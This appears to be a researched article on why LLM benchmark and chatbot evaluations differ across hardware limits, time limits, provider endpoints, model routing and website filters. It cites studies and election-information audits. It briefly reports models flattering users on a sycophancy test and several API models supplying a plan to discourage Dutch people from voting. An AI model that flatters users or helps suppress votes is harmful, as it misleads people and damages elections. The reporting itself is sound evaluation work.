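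More resources do not always help. When the AI company Z.ai repaired the same benchmark earlier, one of its changes was to reduce the number of processor cores visible to a task, because building software on all of them at once used up the memory. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai's environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

### Time limits and slow responses

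A shortage of memory can also delay an agent. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a soft limit that slows a container instead of killing it. The soft limit prevented crashes, but when it was too low, the agent's commands almost stopped. If the test has a time limit, the harness may then record a timeout with no sign of a memory problem.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 allowed between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). On version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs timed out. They then gave agents up to 32 times as long. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. The extra time removed most of that gap and shrank GPT-5.4 mini's gap from 30 points to 5, so both gaps had mostly reflected speed.

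Part of that speed depends on the API. Waiting for the model took 40–45% of the total time in the runs Zheng and colleagues measured. Suppose a run with a 15-minute limit normally takes 12 minutes, 5 of them spent waiting for the model. If responses take 50% longer, the run finishes in 14.5 minutes, but if they take twice as long, it needs 17 minutes and fails. Latency matters less when commands take up more of the run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on scientific tasks and found that running code took most of the time.

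Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, 2026) saw in their Terminal-Bench 2.0 logs that slow model calls and retries used up the time available for solving the task. Running several tasks on one machine also slowed the downloads that nearly all the tasks needed. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 models with and without the benchmark's time and memory limits, five times per task. The table shows four of the models.

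| Model | Score with limits | Score without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were practically tied with the limits, but GPT-5.2 led by 8 points without them. Comparing published scores can also be misleading, because the developers of the Qwen models publish results without the limits while other developers publish results with them. The experiment removed both limits at once, so it can't show how much of each gain came from more time, let alone from faster API responses.

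Anthropic reports anecdotally that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because API latency varies with traffic, but it has not measured the effect. The clearest measurement of latency's effect comes from robot tasks in *Roboclock* (2026), which counts the wait for each model response against the time available. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.8% to 3.0% when its API speed increased from 18 to 26 tokens per second, and Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 1.0% to 8.2% when its speed increased from 22 to 36. Many of these tasks allow only a few seconds, so the effect on a 15-minute coding task could be much smaller.

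An evaluator could test Anthropic's suspicion by running the same coding tasks at busy and quiet hours, with both the normal time limit and a much longer one. If scores fall at busy hours only under the normal limit, slow responses are the likely cause. If they fall equally under both limits, the model's answers may have become worse. The harness should give the agent the same instructions in both cases, because *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found that changing the stated limit changes how long agents work and how well they score.

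Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat the time limit as part of the task. In September 2025 they removed the top entry, an agent called OB-1, because its developers had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a five-minute limit. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares this to giving one student more time in an exam. OB-1 regained first place after its developers reran it with the correct limits, so the extra time had not decided its rank. Readers often lack the information to repeat this check. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found no documented time limit in 47 of the 61 benchmark citations it examined.

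### Tasks that evaluators leave out

Some evaluators drop tasks that do not run properly on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems because of infrastructure issues. It also reports that GPT-5's score used 477 problems and Claude Sonnet 3.7's used 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch AI uses 484, leaving out problems for reasons such as tests that need network access or software versions that conflict.

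If a model solves 358 of 477 problems, its published score is 75.1%. On all 500 problems, it would have scored 71.6% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 76.2% if it solved them all. The actual difference between the published score and the 500-problem score is probably much smaller than these extremes suggest. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its own 16 problems would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

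Dropping a broken task can make a score more accurate. In the original SWE-bench, some tests could fail just because of the operating system or Python version, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Comparisons remain fair if an evaluator chooses the tasks to drop in advance and drops the same ones for every model. But dropping whichever tasks crash during each model's run can favour models that use more memory, because their crashes no longer count as failures.

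### Gaps of less than three points

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. It points out that scores varied by just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, and that ordinary statistical error adds another 1 to 2 points.

For many published results, the statistical error alone is larger. Gupta and colleagues ran each of the 89 tasks five times and had margins of error of about 4 to 4.6 points on most scores. At a success rate of 60%, a simple binomial margin of 2 points would require about 2,300 runs, or 26 per task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs also vary by several points when the resources are fixed.

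Later studies also suggest that 3 points is often too low a threshold. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared every pair among the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on SWE-bench Verified. It found no significant differences on either benchmark, although its test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points. On *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which has about 160 tasks, gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points between neighbouring models were not significant, while gaps of 3.7 and 3.8 points narrowly were.

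*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) proposes a better rule than a single cutoff. It calls one agent better than another only if the confidence interval for the difference between them excludes zero and the difference is at least 2 points. The confidence interval accounts for the number of tasks and runs, and the 2-point minimum screens out differences too small to matter. Neither condition corrects for mismatched resources, which changed the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by about 9 points.

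Statistical error remains even when models are tested with the same setup. On October 1, 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) were Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64%, GPT-6 Astra at 87.27% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.77%. All three used the same harness, but the gaps between them are too small to show which model is best.

Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's calibration method, with help from Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report. For version 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach, according to Terminal-Bench. Any change to the resources now requires a new major version and fresh runs, so scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 can't be compared directly.

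## Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An evaluator who fixes the memory, time limits and harness can still get a different score next month because the provider has changed what it serves. Rerunning a benchmark can show that the score has moved, but a score can fall sharply when a model's default behaviour has changed and its ability has not, as a well-known 2023 study of ChatGPT shows.

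### How new habits looked like lost ability

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered at the same time through its API. In the first version of the study, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

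Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a program that always answers "yes" would score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score 0%. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". Even when GPT-4 listed the divisors to check, it usually gave an answer without checking them. They concluded that GPT-4 had been equally bad in both months and that only its usual answer had changed.

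In October 2023 Chen and colleagues published a revised version with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, which seems to contradict the critique. But the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A program that called a number composite if it was even or ended in 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84% on the revised test. The March score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes.

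One real change was that the June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. In March the instruction had raised GPT-4's accuracy on the revised test from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made almost no difference.

The programming test had a similar problem. It counted an answer as correct only if the code ran exactly as GPT-4 delivered it, and the share of correct answers fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put its code between formatting marks that chat windows use to display code but Python cannot run. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. That is a rise from 26 to 35 on a test of only 50 problems, so the June version was, if anything, better at programming.

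Formatting changes could also raise a score. On a test in which an agent searched Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the agent software could not read, so the software returned an error.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt). Their critique concerns claims about capability, so it does not undermine the study's findings on refusals, which are behaviour. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and its response rate on an opinion survey fell from 97.6% to 22.1%.

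In the survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed between March and June. As a control, the researchers ran each version twice. Only 2.8% of opinions changed between runs for March and 7.0% for June, so sampling variation could not explain the 27% change. This comparison needed no grading because it measured only whether the answers changed.

### How far providers differ

Two providers can also serve different versions of a model under the same name at the same time. *Token Arena* compared 19 endpoints serving the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B in 2026. Their scores on the 30 mathematics problems of AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points. (The abstract gives 12.5 points, which does not match the results table.) Thirteen endpoints ran the model with 16-bit numbers, and six ran versions quantized to 8 bits. The quantized versions scored 9.0 points lower on average.

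Those figures imply almost no variation within either group. With the within-question variance of 0.08 used earlier, a single run of 30 problems has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the endpoints would agree this closely only if each score averaged roughly 300 runs. Rounding a model's numbers can plausibly lower its scores, but the size of this effect needs replication. The six endpoints carried labels such as "Turbo" or "FP8", so the providers had not hidden the difference. However, a customer may not know that "Turbo" can mean fewer bits.

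Unofficial resellers make it harder to know which model an endpoint serves. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send requests, and found 187 research papers that had used them. It audited 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a set of questions and searches a database for the model with the most similar answers.

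Eleven endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. One sold as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and two sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its ordinary chat model. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini matched the full GPT-5, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

The nearest match in the database can also be wrong. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025. A model that small would probably have done much worse. The resellers may have used a model missing from the database, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

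Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers had switched off or reduced its reasoning. The three services scored within a point of each other, which points to a common cause. That cause could also be a fault in the family of open-source relay software that most of the 17 services used, or a problem in how the auditors' harness handled all three.

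### Comparing two samples of text

Fingerprinting depends on a database of known models, but an evaluator who only wants to know whether two endpoints differ can compare them directly. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect one sample of answers from a reference and another from the endpoint being tested, then test whether both could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a copy on the evaluator's own machine for an open-weight model, or the same endpoint at an earlier date for a closed one.

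The test has four steps:

1. Send a set of prompts, such as 25, to both sources about ten times each, with the same settings.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. This count is the similarity $k$.
3. Average the similarity over pairs within the reference sample ($\bar k_{PP}$), pairs within the endpoint's sample ($\bar k_{QQ}$) and pairs with one answer from each ($\bar k_{PQ}$).
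4. Combine the three averages into an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions, and average it over the prompts:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\bar k_{PQ}$$

If both sources serve the same distribution, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, and the estimate is close to zero. Suppose the reference returns "the film was good" and "the film was long", while the endpoint returns "this film felt good" and "this film felt long". If each word counts as one token, the two answers within each sample match at three positions. Pairs from different samples match at one or two positions, averaging 1.5. The estimate is $3+3-2\times1.5=3$.

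To decide whether a value is too large to be chance, the evaluator can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two new groups and recalculate the value each time. In the example, the other ways to split the four sentences give 0 or −3. Four sentences are too few to decide, but with hundreds of answers the shuffled values show what chance alone would produce.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

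Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints deviated from the weights Meta released. The researchers counted an endpoint as deviating only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

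That distance does not prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. The endpoint's answers varied less than the reference answers, which would also happen if Perplexity ran the correct weights at a lower temperature than the auditors had requested. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company disclosed that it used quantization. Either the test did not detect the quantization or the company had not applied it to those endpoints. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

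### Tracking token probabilities

An evaluator who sees only a model's text needs about 10,000 answers to estimate a 50% probability to within one percentage point. Some APIs report the probability directly as a log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token. A probability of 50% has a log-probability of −0.69.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output. The API returns the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, partly because of other users' traffic, so the method compares averages. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in an earlier and a later sample, and $m$ is the number of tokens, the test statistic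 is

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test then gives the probability that chance alone would produce a value of $S$ at least this large. Suppose an evaluator has three readings from Monday and three from Tuesday, each with log-probabilities for two tokens.

| Reading | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 | −0.30 | −1.40 |
| Monday 2 | −0.32 | −1.36 |
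| Monday 3 | −0.31 | −1.38 |
| Tuesday 1 | −0.41 | −1.20 |
| Tuesday 2 | −0.40 | −1.22 |
| Tuesday 3 | −0.42 | −1.21 |

Token A averages −0.31 on Monday and −0.41 on Tuesday, a difference of 0.10. Token B averages −1.38 and −1.21, a difference of 0.17. The statistic is the average of the two differences, 0.135.

If nothing changed overnight, the day labels are arbitrary, and all 20 ways of dividing the six readings into two groups of three were equally likely. Swapping Monday 3 with Tuesday 1, for example, shrinks the differences to 0.033 and 0.050, which gives a statistic of about 0.042. Only the original division and the same division with the two days exchanged reach 0.135. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%.

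With three readings a day, the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 10%, however large the change. With four a day, there are 70 ways to divide the readings into two equal groups, and a clean separation between the days gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 3%. With ten or more readings per group, there are too many divisions to list, so the software tries a random sample of them.

To measure accuracy, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. They gave some versions a little extra training, and in others they removed a fraction of the weights or added random noise. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher value to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and would cost $0.14 for a year of hourly monitoring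 at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 and would cost $146, and a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332.

Many of the benchmark's changes are tiny, which favours a very sensitive test. A single step of extra training is unlikely to matter to most evaluations, and Model Equality Testing is much better at detecting when a whole model has been substituted. The price of $0.14 also covers only one request an hour. In live monitoring, the researchers compared each window of 24 hourly readings with the 24 before it, so after a change it takes a day for the later window to contain only new readings.

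They monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly for more than four months. With a 5% threshold, hourly tests of one unchanged endpoint would produce about 438 false alarms a year, so they reported a change only when the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule probably missed some smaller changes, but it flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year.

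Nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also works only where the API reports log-probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did.

### Watching prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

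*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), that needs only the text of the answer. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and at a low temperature the sampler then picks the token that now scores highest almost every time.

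For two tokens whose scores differ by $g$, the sampler's formula gives the leading token a probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

If a change to the model turns a tie into a gap of 0.02, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.5% at temperature 1, but to 88% at temperature 0.01. The amount of information that one answer carries about the gap is

$$I=\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

| Gap between the two scores | Information at temperature 1 | Information at temperature 0.1 |
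|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 0.25 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0045 |

Lowering the temperature makes a tied prompt a hundred times as informative and an ordinary prompt nearly useless. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, in general, as the temperature approaches zero, the information grows without limit for a tied prompt and shrinks to zero for any other prompt.

Rounding creates some exact ties, which should otherwise almost never occur, and small numerical differences between requests can change which token is chosen in a near-tie. The method therefore benefits from the same noise that makes answers vary at temperature zero. On a batch-invariant server, a repeated prompt would normally give the same token every time at temperature zero, so an evaluator would have to search at a slightly higher temperature.

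To find border inputs, the evaluator sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. The evaluator then samples each one 50 times as a reference. Later comparisons need only a few new answers. In the simplest version of the test, the evaluator reports a change if any token appears in one sample but not the other.

The number of new answers matters. If $k$ tokens are equally likely, and the evaluator has $n_1$ reference answers and $n_2$ new ones, the false alarm rate for an unchanged endpoint is at most

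$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

When two tokens are tied and a test compares 50 reference answers with three new ones, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving three identical new answers, the same as the chance of three fair coin tosses all landing the same way. With ten new answers, the chance falls to 0.2%. The researchers kept three new answers per prompt but used five prompts and averaged the differences between the old and new distributions. An unchanged model has about a 0.1% chance of giving three identical answers to each of the five prompts.

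B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, with hourly monitoring costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at about the same cost. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. They could not use the method on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because they could not see the first output token.

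They also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's change log confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters.

| Test | What the API must return | AUC on small changes | Hourly monitoring for a year | Findings on live endpoints |
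|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, up to 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 | 11 of 31 deviated from the reference |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| B3IT | One token for each of five prompts | 0.9 | $2.20 | 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |

The AUC for B3IT comes from a different set of models, so the small difference between the last two tests is little evidence that either is better. An evaluator can use log-probability tracking where the API supports it and B3IT elsewhere. Model Equality Testing costs more but works on the evaluator's own prompts, including those with long answers.

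### Why a positive result does not name the cause

All three tests detect a difference in output, which many layers of the serving system can produce. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues include new weights, quantization, edited system prompts, different hardware and updated server software among the possible changes. They write that they "do not attempt to distinguish between the sources of change", because any of these can affect users of the endpoint. An evaluator trying to explain a rise in refusals, however, needs to distinguish a new system prompt from a new type of chip.

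The details of a change sometimes give a clue to its cause. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. New weights would almost certainly have changed the probabilities, so the researchers suspect a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. The test *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, so a positive result at least shows how the writing differs.

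An open-weight model allows a better test, because the evaluator can run reference copies at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. If an endpoint's answers differ from the 16-bit copy's but not from the 8-bit copy's, quantization is the leading explanation, though another change could have a similar effect.

Some positive results are also false. Zhang and colleagues checked Model Equality Testing on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of which served substituted models. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 4.67% of tests and missed substitutions in 18.67%. If 100 out of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, a test with these error rates would flag about 81 of those and 42 honest ones. About a third of the flagged endpoints would be honest, so a flagged endpoint needs a second test before anyone accuses its provider.

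### What a clean result can miss

Finding no difference between two endpoints is evidence only for the prompts and period tested. The single-letter prompt "x" does not trigger a filter for biology questions or fill a long context window, so a test that uses only that prompt could miss a fault in the filter or in long-context handling. Tests that check only the first token can also miss a change that makes answers end sooner.

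These tests can also miss a fault that affects few requests. In early August 2025, misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If it struck each request independently at that rate, a window of 24 readings would have an 82% chance of containing no misrouted requests.

A provider could also treat test traffic differently. A one-letter prompt that arrives every hour is easy to recognise, and the provider could send it to an unmodified copy of the model or return a stored answer. The log-probability researchers note that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if discovered. They did not report any cases of it. Ordinary restrictions can also interfere with testing. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from the GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there.

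An evaluator can make selective treatment harder by running Model Equality Testing on prompts from the evaluation itself, through the same account and during the same hours. The provider would then have to give the whole evaluation special treatment. To check whether ordinary customers get the same model, the evaluator would also need to send those prompts from accounts the provider cannot link to the test.

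## Filters, model switching and hidden prompts in consumer chatbots

An endpoint can pass all these tests and still behave differently from the chatbot that uses the same model, because websites such as ChatGPT and Gemini have a product layer that an API test can miss. Evaluators who want to assess the whole product therefore have to test the website, where this layer is harder to control.

### Which model answers the question

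The model name shown in a chat window does not always identify the model that writes the answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT could pass a question to the slower reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking, without the user choosing it, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*. After a free user sent ten messages within five hours, ChatGPT switched them to the smaller GPT-5 mini.

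By mid-2026, according to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before being switched to a mini version. The limit for free users could vary with "system conditions" and individual usage, so two free accounts might change models at different points in the same test.

Suppose an evaluator with a Plus account sends 200 questions within three hours. The full model answers the first 160 and the mini version answers the last 40. If the full model gets 90% right and the mini version 70%, the total score is 86%. If the last 40 questions all concern medicine, ChatGPT will look weak at medicine. Shuffling the questions prevents this. If the drop always begins at message 161, the quota is the likely cause.

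The rules for consumer chatbots change quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop limiting text-only messages on free and Go accounts, as Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reports. It also announced that GPT-5.6 Luna was replacing GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. If an evaluator's scores for free accounts changed that month, either the new default model or the end of the message limit could have caused the change.

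Some models are available through a chatbot or an API, but not both. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but made no change to the API (OpenAI, 2026). An API test of GPT-4o the following month therefore evaluated a model that ChatGPT no longer offered.

### Memory, local time and monitoring

A chatbot may also add information about the user to the prompt. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), temporary chats ignore memory, custom instructions and plugins by default. Since late August 2026, users have been able to turn these on when starting a temporary chat. Evaluators should leave them off and record the setting, because a tester's saved preferences could otherwise affect the results.

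Another August update gave ChatGPT better information about the user's local time. Spreading a test over the day helps average out changes in server load, but it may now also change the information the model receives about the user, even though the evaluator's text stays the same. The date in Llama's prompt template changes the model's input in the same way.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. The monitor can pause or stop a conversation, which a tester might mistake for the model abandoning the task.

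### A dispute over election answers

In 2024 a test of election information started a public argument over whether API results show how a chatbot behaves. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and other experts. They used APIs to ask five models 26 questions a voter might have, then rated the 130 answers. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. For example, GPT-4 answered that Texans could wear a MAGA hat to vote, which state law forbids.

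Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2, the model tested, was for developers. The company said it had put the same questions to Meta AI, its public chatbot, and most of the answers directed users to official sources. Proof News replied that many apps run on these APIs, so voters may use them without knowing it. Both arguments are sound, but they concern different products. The test is evidence about apps built on Llama 2 without extra safeguards, and it can't show what Meta AI told voters.

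How the testers accessed the models may also have affected the ratings. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* explains that they used DeepInfra for Llama 2 and Mixtral, and OpenRouter for Gemini. Some answers stopped early, and the software passed them to the raters unchanged because the testers considered such cut-offs real-world model behaviour. Raters judged 38% of all answers incomplete, and output limits or faults at the hosting companies may have caused some of those.

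Proof News then put six of the questions to the free chatbots. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI always linked to a government website and Gemini always suggested a Google search. ChatGPT and Claude never recommended the voter information sites their developers had promised, and Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" for the delay. But the two chatbots answered the question about the hat more accurately than their APIs had.

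That improvement can't be credited to the websites alone. The API test used GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the websites ran ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Proof News had also sent the companies the six questions beforehand, which gave them a chance to correct the answers.

### A filter that depended on language and route

*Chatbots* (Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research group AI Forensics, studied filters that Microsoft and Google had added to keep their chatbots from answering election questions. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) calls such a filter "active" moderation because it works on top of the model, and calls changes made by further training "passive" moderation.

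In July 2024 the researchers sent Microsoft's Copilot 50 questions about the European election and 50 about the American one. They translated each into nine other languages and sent every version twice, for a total of 2,000 queries. The table shows how often Copilot blocked questions in four of the languages.

| Language | European election | US election |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
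| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| German | 28% | 20% |

The difference between English and German is far too large to be due to chance. Counting every block as a refusal by the model would have made the model seem much more cautious in English. When the researchers changed only the name of the European election, the share of blocked prompts also varied, from 62% to 81%.

Gemini's website blocked 98 of 100 election questions in five languages. The other two were requests in German for a list of the latest election news, and Gemini returned links to YouTube Music, including a Dua Lipa song. The German for "list" is "Listen", so the system may have treated it as the English word.

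In April, Gemini's website refused all ten prompts in an earlier set, most of which asked for campaign strategies. In July the researchers sent these prompts in English to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models through their APIs, and none of the 110 outputs was a refusal. Five of the eleven models supplied a plan to discourage Dutch people from voting when asked for one. Google had evidently put its election filter on the website but not on the API.

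The report exaggerates the contrast between Gemini and Copilot. It compares Gemini's 98% block rate with a rate of about 50% for Copilot "on the same English prompts", but 50% is Copilot's average over ten languages. In English, Copilot blocked at least 90% of prompts.

Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues repeated the European questions on Copilot in four languages. The share blocked had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. The first test was automated and in the second they entered the prompts by hand, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points. Microsoft had probably relaxed the filter, and the researchers discovered the change only by chance.

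### Election answers that shrank to nine words

A similar change interrupted a study before the 2026 midterms. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, as voters see them. In late January, Google's summaries averaged about 225 words. From about February 2, many consisted of a nine-word sentence and a list of links. Later in February, full summaries returned on a few days and then disappeared again.

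Spot checks on other subjects produced summaries on the same days, so a general fault in Google's service is unlikely. The researchers also tested an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic pages, and all 79 answers it received were lists of links. But they only began using that account on February 2, so they can't tell whether its history affected the answers.

The change also makes the accuracy results harder to interpret. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of Google's answers contained a factual error, compared with none in early 2026. A reply without prose contains hardly any claims to check, so the error rate could have fallen partly because Google had stopped answering. ChatGPT kept writing full answers and its error rate also fell, from 8.2% to zero, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

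States United asked Google AI why the format had changed, and the reply mentioned fewer errors and more revenue. A model can produce a plausible explanation without information about the company's decision, so the reply is weak evidence of Google's reasons.

Other election audits still rely mainly on APIs. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They used OpenRouter for five models and entered the prompts for Meta's chatbot by hand. They turned on web search to imitate what voters see, but warn that an API may lack a website's system prompts, filters and election safeguards. Meta's model had the lowest share of accurate and complete answers in English, at 61%. It was also the only one tested as a product, so the effect of the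 model can't be separated from the effect of how it was accessed.

### The same questions by both routes

In the most careful comparison, Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to seven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google systems through both the API and the website between March and May 2026. They used nine benchmarks and asked each question five times by each route. Each question started a new chat with memory off. They sent at most 150 questions every three hours to stay within the providers' limits.

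All seven systems were less accurate on the websites than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points and by 3.4 points on average. The largest gap was in a test of flattery, which presents two versions of a personal dispute with the blame reversed and checks whether the model sides with the storyteller both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API, so an API test would have understated how often the website flattered its users.

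Testing through the website instead of the API could also change which model scored best. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 on the website.

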